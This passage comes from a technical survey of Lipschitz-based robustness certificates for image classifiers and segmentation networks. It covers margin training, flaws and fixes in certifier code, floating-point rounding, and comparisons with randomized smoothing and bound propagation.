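No smaller factor would work for all networks. For example, the network $F(x) = (x, -x)/2^{1/p}$, which maps a single number to two scores, has joint Lipschitz constant 1. At an input $x > 0$, its margin is $2^{1/q}x$, so the certified radius is $x$. The decision flips at zero, which is exactly distance $x$ away.

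If the inputs and scores are measured in different norms, the norm on the scores determines $q$, and $L$ must be the Lipschitz constant from the input norm to the score norm.

### A sharper form for the last layer

The proof allows the two scores to move in opposite directions as far as $L$ permits. In many networks they cannot, because both depend on the same features in similar ways. Tsuzuku and colleagues take this into account when the last layer is linear. Let $z(x)$ be the features that enter this layer, $L_{\text{sub}}$ a Lipschitz bound for $z$ in the 2-norm, and $w_i$ the row of the last weight matrix $W$ that computes the score of class $i$. The lead over class $j$ is

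$$F_y(x) - F_j(x) = (w_y - w_j) \cdot z(x) + \text{constant},$$

so it changes by at most $\|w_y - w_j\|_2\, L_{\text{sub}}\, \|\delta\|_2$. This gives the certified radius

$$\min_{j \neq y} \frac{F_y(x) - F_j(x)}{\|w_y - w_j\|_2\, L_{\text{sub}}}.$$

The vector $w_y - w_j$ is $W^\top$ applied to a vector with 1 in position $y$, −1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the norm of $w_y - w_j$ is at most $\sqrt{2}\,\|W\|_2$, and the new radius is at least as large as the radius from the general form with $L = \|W\|_2\, L_{\text{sub}}$. For example, if the rows of $W$ are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, the spectral norm is $\sqrt{1.6}$, and the general form divides the margin by $\sqrt{3.2}\, L_{\text{sub}}$. The distance between the rows is $\sqrt{0.8}$, so the new radius divides the margin by $\sqrt{0.8}\, L_{\text{sub}}$ and is twice as large.

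A class other than the runner-up can set the limit. If the runner-up's score is 1 below the winner's and its row is 0.5 away from the winner's row, its ratio is 2. A third class with a score 1.5 below the winner's and a row 1.5 away has a ratio of 1, so the minimum comes from that class.

### From a dense block to a radius

Take the two-layer dense block from earlier, whose new-feature functions have the constants 1 and 0.5 and whose bound is $\sqrt{2.5}$ for $p = 2$. A final linear layer with spectral norm 1 computes the scores, so the composition rule gives $L = \sqrt{2.5}$. If the scores for some input are 5, 3 and −1, the margin is 2 and the certified radius is

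$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2} \cdot \sqrt{2.5}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.89.$$

Any change to the input with a 2-norm below 0.89 leaves the prediction unchanged. If the predicted class's row in the final layer is at distance 1 from each of the other two rows, the sharper form gives a radius of $2/\sqrt{2.5} \approx 1.26$.

The factor $2^{1/q}$ grows with $p$, while the block's bound shrinks. If all the constants in this example held in the other norms too, the results would be:

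| Norm | Factor | Block bound | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 1$ | 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
| $p = 2$ | 1.41 | 1.58 | 0.89 |
| $p = \infty$ | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The ∞-norm thus gives back part of what it saved in the concatenation. (Each radius is a length in its own norm, so the last column does not compare equal quantities.)

### Why a small constant proves nothing by itself

Multiplying all scores by a positive number $c$ changes the margin to $cM$ and the Lipschitz bound to $cL$, so the radius stays the same. Dividing the scores by a large enough number makes any Lipschitz network 1-Lipschitz, but each prediction still flips at the same perturbations. Tsuzuku and colleagues raise this point against Parseval networks, an earlier method that aimed to limit the Lipschitz constant without tying it to the margin.

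A large margin does not ensure robustness by itself. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24, which a margin of only 0.34 is enough to guarantee.

The certified radius depends on the ratio $M/L$, and ordinary training does little to encourage a larger ratio. The usual loss is the cross-entropy $-\log p_t$, where $p_t$ is the softmax probability of the true class $t$. Once a network classifies an input correctly, scaling up its scores lowers this loss but raises $M$ and $L$ by the same factor.

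### Lipschitz-margin training

Tsuzuku and colleagues build the certificate into the loss. The user chooses a radius $c$ that the network should reach on the training data. In the 2-norm, this requires the true class to lead every other class by at least $\sqrt{2}\,cL$. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Compute the scores of the training inputs.
2. Estimate $L$ from the current weights, with one step of the power method per layer.
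3. Add $\sqrt{2}\,cL$ to every score except that of the true class.
4. Apply the softmax and the cross-entropy to the altered scores.
5. Update the weights with the gradient of this loss, including its dependence on $L$.

With the scores 5, 3 and −1 from above, $L = \sqrt{2.5}$ and $c = 1$, the addition is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, and the altered scores are 5, 5.24 and 1.24. The network classified the input correctly with a loss of 0.13, but with the altered scores the second class is ahead and the loss is 0.83. Training on this loss increases the margin and decreases $L$. Scaling the scores no longer helps, because the addition grows with them.

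In practice this penalty can make training unstable. Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore cap the addition at the current margin. In the example the addition would be 2, so the first two scores would tie. When the prediction is wrong, they add nothing. They also start with a small $c$ and raise it to its target over the first five passes through the data. Choosing the target is a compromise, because for a very large $c$ the best network is one that gives every input the same scores. One could also choose a different $c$ for each pair of classes, such as a larger one for telling humans from cats than for telling two breeds of cat apart.

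### Logit annealing

In a network that is 1-Lipschitz by construction, $L$ is fixed, so the certified radius can grow only if the margin does. The margins cannot all grow without limit, because the certified balls of two inputs with different predictions cannot overlap. If the inputs are a distance $d$ apart in the 2-norm, their margins add up to at most $\sqrt{2}\,Ld$.

An earlier loss nevertheless rewarded every increase in every margin, by subtracting a multiple of the margin from the cross-entropy. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* argues that this wastes a Lipschitz network's limited capacity on inputs that already have large margins. Its replacement, the logit annealing loss, is

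$$-T\,(1 - p_t)^\beta \log p_t, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{F(x) - \xi e_t}{T}\right),$$

where $e_t$ is the vector with a 1 at the true class and zeros elsewhere. The offset $\xi$, the temperature $T$ and the exponent $\beta$ are positive numbers that the user sets.

The calculation first subtracts $\xi$ from the true class's score. This affects the softmax in the same way as adding $\xi$ to all the other scores, so the step is the same as in Lipschitz-margin training, but with a fixed amount. Dividing by $T$ then controls how sharply the probabilities react to differences between scores. Finally, the annealing factor $(1 - p_t)^\beta$ shrinks the loss toward zero as $p_t$ approaches 1. For $\beta = 2$, it multiplies the loss by 0.25 at $p_t = 0.5$ and by 0.0001 at $p_t = 0.99$. Inputs with a large margin therefore hardly affect the weights, and training concentrates on the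 rest.

The paper compared the certified radii that three losses produced on CIFAR-100:

| Loss | Median radius | Variance | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.258 | 0.073 | 1.21 |
| Cross-entropy with margin reward | 0.275 | 0.100 | 1.48 |
| Logit annealing | 0.284 | 0.080 | 1.05 |

The margin reward raised the median radius but also spread the radii out, with a longer tail of very large ones. Logit annealing raised the median further with less spread, as it was designed to do. The gain over plain cross-entropy is about 10%.

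### The limits of a certificate

A certified prediction can be wrong. The proof does not use the true label, so if a network confidently misclassifies a cat as a dog, the certificate guarantees the same error for every image within the certified radius. A classifier that always outputs "dog" has an infinite radius at every input. Certified robust accuracy therefore counts a certified input only if the network classifies it correctly, and Massena and colleagues set the radius of a misclassified input to zero.

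The norm may not match the changes that matter. In a 28 × 28 greyscale image with pixel values from 0 to 1, a change to one pixel has a 2-norm of at most 1, so a radius above 1 rules out every single-pixel attack, as Tsuzuku and colleagues point out. But brightening all 784 pixels by 0.05 has a 2-norm of 1.4, and shifting the picture sideways by one pixel can have a much larger 2-norm, although neither changes what the picture shows. Text needs a different distance, and Brau and colleagues describe a certificate for text classifiers whose radius is a number of edits.

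The radius is a lower bound on the distance from $x$ to the nearest input with a different prediction, so a small radius does not show that a nearby attack exists. The actual distance may be much larger, since $L$ may overestimate the true Lipschitz constant or the network may be steep only far away from $x$. Massena and colleagues add that the certificate allows for every change in the scores of a given size, including changes that no nearby input produces.

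Tsuzuku and colleagues compared certified radii with the sizes of perturbations found by an attack on a small convolutional network. With ordinary training, the median certified radius was 0.012 and the median perturbation size was 0.97, about 80 times as large. They attributed a factor of about 40 to the difference between their Lipschitz bound and the steepest slope they found by sampling. The true Lipschitz constant may be higher than that slope, which would make this factor smaller. After Lipschitz-margin training, the median ratio of perturbation size to certified radius was 1.72.

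The gap closes completely when the sign of a single score decides between two classes and that score has slope 1 everywhere near the decision boundary, because its absolute value then equals the distance to the boundary. Brau and colleagues call networks built to have this property signed distance classifiers.

### Errors in the computed bound

The proof requires $L$ to be at least the true Lipschitz constant, but the $L$ that software computes can be smaller. Stopping the power method early underestimates a spectral norm, and because $L$ is in the denominator of the radius, the radius comes out too large. In the earlier 2 × 2 example, the estimate after one step was about 0.5% too low. The same relative error in every layer of a 58-layer chain would make the certified radius 37% too large.

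Networks that are 1-Lipschitz by construction can have the same problem if the construction is iterative. The logit annealing paper reports that LOT, which orthogonalises weights by Newton's method, can lose orthogonality for unfavourable parameters even in 64-bit arithmetic. The paper's own layer avoids iteration by using the matrix $I - 2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$, which is orthogonal for any real matrix $V$ with linearly independent columns.

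Ordinary programming errors can be worse. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three flaws in the published code for globally robust networks, a method by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson. That method adds a "not certified" class to the network. The score of this class is the highest that any rival could reach relative to the predicted class under a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$. If it exceeds the predicted class's score, the prediction has no certificate.

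The first flaw was in the power method. After each step, the code divided a vector by its length, adding $10^{-9}$ to the length to avoid dividing by zero. For layers with small weights, the length was far below $10^{-9}$, so the vector shrank and the estimated norm came out too low. Tobler and colleagues exploited this with an ordinary, non-robust network for MNIST digits. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the function essentially unchanged. The code then counted 98.42% of the test images as correctly classified and certified at a radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

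The second flaw concerned ties. When computing the extra class's score, the code was supposed to leave out only the top-scoring class, but it left out every class tied with it. If all scores are equal, no classes remain and the code certifies the prediction at any radius, although the input lies exactly on a decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such inputs, and Tobler and colleagues found them for all three image classifiers they tried.

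The third came from floating-point arithmetic, in which computers keep only a limited number of digits. With weights of about $10^{-38}$, the computed Lipschitz bound was zero, so the code certified everything.

### A formally verified certifier

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about code. They specified that whenever the program outputs "certified", no input within the stated 2-norm distance has a different prediction, and Dafny verified that the code meets this specification. The proof takes a few standard facts as axioms, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

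The program computes with exact fractions. It bounds each spectral norm from above by Gram iteration, rounding the intermediate matrices to 16 decimal places to keep the fractions manageable and adding a bound on the resulting error. It computes square roots with Heron's method, which also approaches the true value from above. It then multiplies the layer norms, replacing the last layer's norm with the distance between two rows of its weight matrix, as in Tsuzuku and colleagues' sharper form.

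The norms have to be computed only once per network, which took 17 minutes for an MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. Each certificate after that took about 8 milliseconds. The verified program certified almost as many test images as the unverified code, with a difference of at most 0.3 percentage points. It handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, and its specification assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers.

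### Rounding inside the network

In practice, networks round after every operation. Murray (2026) shows in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that this rounding can invalidate even the verified certificates. The rounded network is not a Lipschitz function, because rounding can make two outputs differ by a fixed amount, however close the inputs are.

The looseness of Lipschitz bounds does not always leave enough room for such errors. Murray found counterexamples for each of the three networks from the earlier paper, but only at radii between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. A search among ordinary 8-bit images found none at the radii that people normally use.

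An attacker who controls the weights can change that. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it with a matching bias in the output layer. Biases do not affect Lipschitz constants, so the certificates hardly changed. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But 32-bit numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding loses the fine differences between scores. The certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3, but for 24 of them Murray found an image within that radius that the network classified differently. On a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

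Murray's remedy subtracts the rounding errors from the margin. Let $\hat m_j(x)$ be the computed lead over class $j$, and $L_j$ a Lipschitz bound for the exact lead. The new check requires, for every $j$,

$$\hat m_j(x) - L_j\,\varepsilon - E_{\text{centre}} - E_{\text{ball}} > 0.$$

Here $E_{\text{centre}}$ bounds the rounding error in the lead at $x$, and $E_{\text{ball}}$ bounds it at every input within distance $\varepsilon$. The argument uses $E_{\text{centre}}$ to relate the computed lead at $x$ to the exact one, the Lipschitz bound to relate the exact leads at $x$ and the perturbed input, and $E_{\text{ball}}$ to relate the exact lead at the perturbed input to the computed one. A recursion through the layers gives both error bounds. Each layer multiplies the incoming error by roughly its spectral norm and adds rounding error proportional to the size of its inputs. A separate check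 rules out numbers too large for the format.

The corrected certifier rejected every false certificate Murray had found. The share of certified test inputs fell by 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points on five of the six networks, but by 27 points on CIFAR-10. Running the network once more in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the actual rounding error recovered about half that loss. The method certified no inputs with 16-bit numbers.

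Murray runs Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and adds a bound on its rounding error. Computing the CIFAR-10 norms this way takes 19.5 seconds, compared with hours for the exact version. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the theory, but not the Python program that implements it.

For dense blocks, concatenation adds no rounding error because it only copies numbers. Batch normalisation does add rounding error, and Murray expects that including it as a separate layer would add one more term to the bound.

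## How large the certificates are in practice

A certified radius can be smaller than the smallest successful attack because the Lipschitz bound is too high, because the network is steep only far from the input, or because the steepest direction near the input does not lead to a decision boundary.

### Where the looseness comes from

Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated the three losses separately. Let $L$ be the computed bound, $L_{\text{global}}$ the true Lipschitz constant and $L_{\text{local}}$ the steepest slope near one input. Leaving out the factor that depends on the norm,

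$$\frac{\text{margin}}{L} \le \frac{\text{margin}}{L_{\text{global}}} \le \frac{\text{margin}}{L_{\text{local}}} \le \text{smallest adversarial perturbation}.$$

For their small convolutional network, the ratios between neighbouring terms were:

| Gap | Ordinary training | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|
| Computed bound and global constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| Global and local constant | 1.13 | 1.02 |
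| Local certificate and attack | 1.82 | 1.15 |

With ordinary training, nearly all of the loss came from multiplying layer bounds. The figure of 39.9 is probably too high, because sampling can miss the steepest slope. Replacing the global constant with a local one would have improved the certificate by only 13%, and even a perfect local constant would have left it 1.8 times smaller than the attack. In a network trained on adversarial examples, this last ratio was above 2.4.

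After Lipschitz-margin training, the median certified radius was 1.02, slightly more than the size of a typical successful attack on the ordinary network. The result is weaker in the ∞-norm, where 1.02 converts to only 0.036. Kolter and Wong had used a different method on the same architecture to guarantee a radius of 0.1 for more than 94% of the examples.

Tsuzuku and colleagues also certified a 16-layer residual network on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. In 2018, they believed it was the largest network with a certificate. More than half of the test images had a certified radius above 0.029, but more than half also withstood an attack of size 0.5, so the certified radii were typically much smaller than the attacks the network could resist. A variant with different downsampling and a fixed training target of 0.1 raised the median radius above 0.08 but lowered accuracy from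 96.4% to 86%.

### A certificate for every pixel

In recent work, the segmentation network of Massena and colleagues comes closest to a certified densely connected network. It follows DeepLabV3, which passes the same features through several parallel convolutions, each with a different spacing between the pixels it reads, and concatenates the results. Because these $N$ convolutions share an input, the network divides their concatenated output by $\sqrt{N}$. Where it adds $N$ outputs instead, it divides by $N$. Most of the remaining layers are orthogonal, and centring layers replace batch normalisation.

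A segmentation network makes one decision per pixel, over a million for a 1024 × 1024 image. Each pixel $\omega$ has its own margin and therefore its own certified radius $R_\omega$. The attacker has one budget for the whole image, so counting every pixel with $R_\omega$ below the attack size $\varepsilon$ as lost would be too pessimistic.

To flip pixel $\omega$, an attack must move that pixel's scores by at least $L R_\omega$. The scores of different pixels occupy separate coordinates of the output, so the $p$-th powers of these movements add up, just as in the derivation of the concatenation bound. The whole output can move by at most $L\varepsilon$. A set $S$ of pixels can therefore flip together only if

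$$\sum_{\omega \in S} R_\omega^p \le \varepsilon^p.$$

If every pixel has a radius of 0.05, for example, an attack with a 2-norm of 0.1 might flip any one of them, but it cannot flip more than four at once, since $4 \cdot 0.05^2 = 0.1^2$. To find the worst case, one adds up the squared radii, smallest first, for as long as the total does not exceed the attack's squared 2-norm. Pixels that the network already misclassifies have radius zero, so they count as lost from the start. The share of pixels that remains is the certified pixel accuracy.

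The Lipschitz constraint lowers accuracy somewhat. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, a Lipschitz network trained purely for accuracy labelled 92.07% of pixels correctly, against 94.41% for the same architecture without constraints. The gap was larger in mean intersection over union, which gives rare classes the same weight as common ones, with 51.80 against 64.55. The Lipschitz network's margins were still too small for useful certificates, so for the certified results Massena and colleagues changed the temperature in the loss, which increases the margins but reduces accuracy.

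A Lipschitz network takes longer to train than an unconstrained one, but the extra work per step does not depend on the batch size. In a test on smaller images, each step took 2.36 times as long as for the unconstrained network with a batch of 30 images, and 1.09 times as long with a batch of 100.

### Comparison with randomized smoothing

The main competitor for 2-norm certificates is randomized smoothing. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the class that wins the vote. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities of the two most frequent classes, and let $\Psi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The certified radius is

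$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Psi^{-1}(p_A) - \Psi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, it is 0.32.

Brau and colleagues explain that this method also gives a Lipschitz certificate. Averaging over noise smooths any function, and after the transformation $\Psi^{-1}$, each class probability has Lipschitz constant at most $1/\sigma$ for any underlying network. The method never bounds individual layers, so concatenation doesn't loosen the bound, and it works with an ordinary DenseNet.

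However, nobody can calculate $p_A$ and $p_B$ exactly, so they have to be estimated by sampling, and the certificate then holds only with a chosen probability. According to *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), certifying a classifier usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of network runs per image, with an error rate below 0.1%. Most evaluations therefore use at most 1,000 test images.

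Massena and colleagues compared their network on Cityscapes with SegCertify, a version of smoothing for segmentation. SegCertify abstains on pixels where the vote is too close, and the researchers counted abstentions as errors.

| Radius | Method | Network runs | Certified pixel accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz bound | 1 | 81.80% | about 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 60 | 53.48% | 59.8 s |
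| 0.1 | SegCertify | 80 | 83.13% | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz bound | 1 | 77.34% | about 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 38.91% | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 84.84% | 63.3 s |

SegCertify's best result is higher at the larger radius because it used 120 samples there rather than 80. With enough samples, smoothing beat the Lipschitz method by 1.3 percentage points at radius 0.1 and by 7.5 at 0.17, but took about 600 times as long. The smoothing figures come from 100 images and the Lipschitz figures from the whole test set, so the small difference at 0.1 may not be meaningful. More accurate smoothing methods exist, but one of them takes 1,204 seconds per image.

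The two methods also used different networks, and smoothing had the advantage of an unconstrained one. To compare the methods on the same network, Massena and colleagues ran SegCertify on their own Lipschitz network, this time on photographs of cats and dogs from the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 samples per image to beat the Lipschitz certificate, which made it about 2,000 times slower. So the better results of smoothing on Cityscapes are probably due in large part to the more accurate base network.

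Both radii are small for images of this size. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation with a 2-norm of 0.1 can change about 650 values by one brightness step each. A colour image of 1024 × 1024 pixels has more than three million values.

### Attacks, small objects and other limits

To see how much the certificates underestimate robustness, Massena and colleagues attacked 500 images from the pet dataset with three methods designed for segmentation and kept the most damaging result for each image. The accuracy under attack was close to the certified accuracy for small perturbations, but the gap widened as the perturbations grew.

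They give three reasons for this. Larger radii call for a network trained to be more robust and less accurate than the one they tested. The larger the score changes the certificate allows for, the less likely any real input is to produce them. Finally, the attacks may have missed the worst perturbation, so the true worst case lies between the two curves.

The certificates are much weaker for small objects, because the attacker can concentrate the whole allowed change on a few pixels. For the "person" class in Cityscapes, Massena and colleagues bounded the intersection over union, which is the number of pixels correctly labelled "person" divided by the number that are "person" in either the prediction or the true labelling. Without an attack it was 47.37%. The guaranteed value fell to 31.76% at radius 0.01 and to 3.83% at 0.1. A radius of 0.01 allows a change of one brightness step in only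 six of the image's three million values. A real attack is very unlikely to do so much damage with such a small change, so most of the drop at that radius probably comes from looseness in the bound.

A medical example has the same problem. The network marks polyps on endoscopy images, and the relevant error is the share of polyp pixels it misses. The certificate guarantees only that this share stays below 61.2% on average at radius 0.1, and below 87.1% at radius 0.3. One run takes about 0.05 seconds, which is fast enough for use during an examination, but a surgeon would want a stronger guarantee.

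Massena and colleagues acknowledge that Lipschitz networks have trouble matching the best smoothed segmentation networks, which use many samples or first remove the noise with a diffusion model. They suggest combining the Lipschitz bound with information about which input pixels can affect which output pixels, which would rule out some score changes that the bound allows but the network cannot produce.

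### Current results for classifiers

LipNeXt appears to have the highest published accuracies among image classifiers with a deterministic 2-norm certificate. The table gives the percentage of test images that the largest reported model in each setting classified correctly, first without a perturbation and then with a certified radius of at least the stated size.

| Dataset | Parameters | No perturbation | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
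|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10, extra images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100, extra images | 512 million | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

The extra images come from a diffusion model. For a radius of 1, which is more common in work on smoothing, Hu and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet model with 2 billion parameters. It classified 41.0% of the images correctly and certified 22.4%.

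On ImageNet at radius 1, the earlier residual design LiResNet had reached 14.2% certified accuracy with 51 million parameters. LipNeXt's lead is much smaller at radius 36/255. There, BRONet, the 86-million-parameter network trained with logit annealing, reached 40.7% using generated images, half a point less than LipNeXt reached without generated images.

Larger models do not always certify more images. On CIFAR-10 without extra images, a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters certified 45.9% of images at radius 108/255, more than the larger model in the table. Hu and colleagues attribute the larger model's lower result to overfitting on a small dataset, and adding generated images removed the problem. AOL, an older design, certified 49.0% at the same radius but classified only 71.6% of unperturbed images correctly.

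On ImageNet, which has more data, enlarging the network continued to raise certified accuracy. In tests with 400 of the classes, quadrupling the width from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing the depth from 8 to 64 layers raised it from 22.4% to 26.9%, but going to 128 layers gave no further improvement.

LipNeXt connects its blocks in a chain, with no skip connections around blocks and no concatenation of a block's input with new features. Each block adds a learned position signal, applies the shift described earlier, with an orthogonal matrix on each side, multiplies by another orthogonal matrix, and replaces some of the entries by their absolute values. The shift splits the channels into five groups and concatenates them again, but the groups share no channels, so the combined function is still 1-Lipschitz without scaling.

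Much of the progress comes from cheaper training. Earlier methods compute an orthogonal matrix from free parameters at every step. Hu and colleagues instead start from an orthogonal matrix $X$ and update it by

$$X \leftarrow X \exp(A), \qquad A^\top = -A,$$

which keeps it orthogonal. Large models need small update steps, so $A$ is small and the first few terms of the exponential series suffice. The truncation errors accumulate, and once per pass through the data the method replaces $X$ by the nearest orthogonal matrix. Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%. Brau and colleagues caution that LipNeXt's low-precision arithmetic makes the Lipschitz constant depend on rounding throughout the pipeline.

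No one appears to have published a DenseNet classifier with a certificate from a global Lipschitz bound. Perugachi-Diaz and colleagues studied the closest architecture, but they used their bound for invertibility. Such certificates may be missing partly because the bound is so large. DenseNet-121 with 1-Lipschitz new-feature functions has a 2-norm Lipschitz bound of about 19 million, even after counting the pooling layers. With a margin of 10, that gives a certified radius of about $4 \times 10^{-7}$. Scaling every concatenation reduces the bound to 1 but also shrinks the features.

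### Interval and linear bound propagation

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) trained DenseNets with a different kind of certificate in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*. Their method bounds the outputs for one set of inputs at a time instead of bounding slopes everywhere.

The simplest version, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit, layer by layer. If $a$ lies between 0 and 7 and $b$ between 0 and 18, then $4a - 2b$ lies between −36 and 28. Concatenation only requires listing the intervals of all the groups. The method takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, but it does not account for the fact that $a$ and $b$ depend on the same input and may never reach their extremes together.

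Linear bound propagation keeps track of that dependence. It looks for linear functions of the input that lie below and above the output on the whole set. The only obstacle is the activation function. If the input $v$ of a ReLU is known to lie between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

$$\alpha v \;\le\; \max(0, v) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(v - l)}{u - l} \qquad \text{for any } 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Starting from the output, the backward version replaces each ReLU by one of these lines, depending on the sign of its coefficient, and works its way to the input. What remains is a bound of the form $a \cdot x + b$. For perturbations of $x_0$ with $p$-norm at most $\varepsilon$, its smallest value is

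$$a \cdot x_0 + b - \varepsilon\,\|a\|_q,$$

with the conjugate exponent $q$.

At a concatenation, the list of coefficients splits into one piece per group. In a dense block, many later layers use the same group, and the algorithm adds up all their coefficients for that group before going further back, so it visits each group only once, however many paths pass through it. Adding first also lets terms cancel. For example, if a layer adds the two halves of $[x; -x]$, the coefficients 1 and −1 sum to zero, which is correct, whereas the concatenation bound and the path-sum bound both give 2.

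A small example from Xu and colleagues makes it possible to compare the methods. The network has two hidden ReLU layers and one output, with the weight matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ -3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At the input $(0, 1)$ the output is 6. For perturbations with an ∞-norm of up to 2, the possible outputs lie in the following ranges:

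| Method | Lowest output | Highest output |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the layers' ∞-norms | −246 | 258 |
| Product of absolute weights | −124 | 136 |
| Intervals | −56 | 32 |
| Linear bounds, backward | −42 | 24.3 |
| True range | −33 | 18.9 |

The Lipschitz bounds in the first two rows are 126 and 65, and under each the output can move by twice the bound. These bounds are by far the loosest, but they hold around every input, whereas the propagation methods must be rerun for each one.

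Propagating linear bounds backward also requires bounds on the input to every ReLU. Computing those with the same method would take one backward pass per unit, which is too slow for a large network. Xu and colleagues instead compute them with interval propagation and use linear bounds only for the last stage. This still takes about one backward pass per class. During training, they treat the loss as the output, so they have only one number to bound.

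With this shortcut, a training pass for a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 took 91 seconds and 27.5 gigabytes of memory, compared with 22 seconds and 6.6 gigabytes for ordinary training. Without the shortcut, the DenseNet did not fit into memory.

The DenseNet's results for ∞-norm perturbations were:

| Dataset and limit | No perturbation | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.97% | 34.91% | 32.43% |
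| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 22.04% | 19.48% | 14.56% |

On CIFAR-10 the certified accuracy is only 2.5 percentage points below the accuracy under attack, so the bounds are nearly tight for a network trained with them. But the accuracy is low, under 44% even without an attack. Dense connections brought no clear advantage. A plain seven-layer convolutional network reached a certified accuracy of 33.38% on CIFAR-10, and a wide residual network reached 15.86% on Tiny-ImageNet.

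These figures are no longer the best for the ∞-norm, as SortNet reaches a higher 40.39% on CIFAR-10 at the same limit. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* reports that 2-norm guarantees from randomized smoothing, when converted to the ∞-norm, can also reach state-of-the-art results. It lists smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the leading methods for the 2-norm as of October 2026.

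### Local Lipschitz bounds

A certificate for radius $\varepsilon$ needs a Lipschitz bound only within distance $\varepsilon$ of the input. Such a local bound can be much smaller than a global one, because a ReLU that outputs zero throughout this region contributes nothing. One can use intervals to find these units and delete their rows and columns from the weight matrices before computing the norms. In the matrix

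$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ -4 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

for instance, deleting the second row lowers the spectral norm from 6.71 to 3.

The formula for a dense layer also holds for local constants. If $f$ has local constant $K$, then $[x; f(x)]$ has local constant exactly $\sqrt{1 + K^2}$ in the 2-norm. Using local constants can therefore tighten the bound for a dense block only through the new-feature functions. Even if all of these functions were constant near some input, the block would still have a local constant of 1 there because it copies its input features.

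More precise bounds take more computation. Luo and colleagues describe Fast-Lip, which bounds the gradient by checking which ReLUs can switch on or off near the input. LipMIP finds exact local constants, but it is practical only for small networks. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021) introduced a local bound efficient enough to use during training, so that the network can learn weights for which the bound is tight. It reported better 2-norm results than earlier Lipschitz methods.

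Whether local bounds are worth the trouble depends on the training. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) proves that if a network's local constants certify a set of points, some other model can certify the same points with its global constant. For two classes, a simple function shows why. Let $S_+$ and $S_-$ be the points of each class with a certified radius of $\varepsilon$. Their certified balls cannot overlap, so the two sets are at least $2\varepsilon$ apart. The function

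$$g(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{dist}(x, S_-) - \mathrm{dist}(x, S_+)\big)$$

is 1-Lipschitz everywhere, its sign gives the class, and its absolute value is at least $\varepsilon$ at every one of the points.

This does not show how to train such a model, but the paper argues that penalising a large global constant helps, because it discourages unnecessary steepness. The ratios at the start of this section fit that argument. In Tsuzuku and colleagues' network, the global constant was only 13% above the local one after ordinary training and 2% above it after Lipschitz-margin training.

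### Semidefinite programming

LipSDP, the semidefinite method mentioned earlier, improves the global bound itself. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced it for ordinary feed-forward networks. It uses a fact about activations that layer norms ignore. When the input of a ReLU changes by $\Delta v$, its output changes by some $\Delta z$ between 0 and $\Delta v$, so

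$$\Delta z\,(\Delta v - \Delta z) \ge 0.$$

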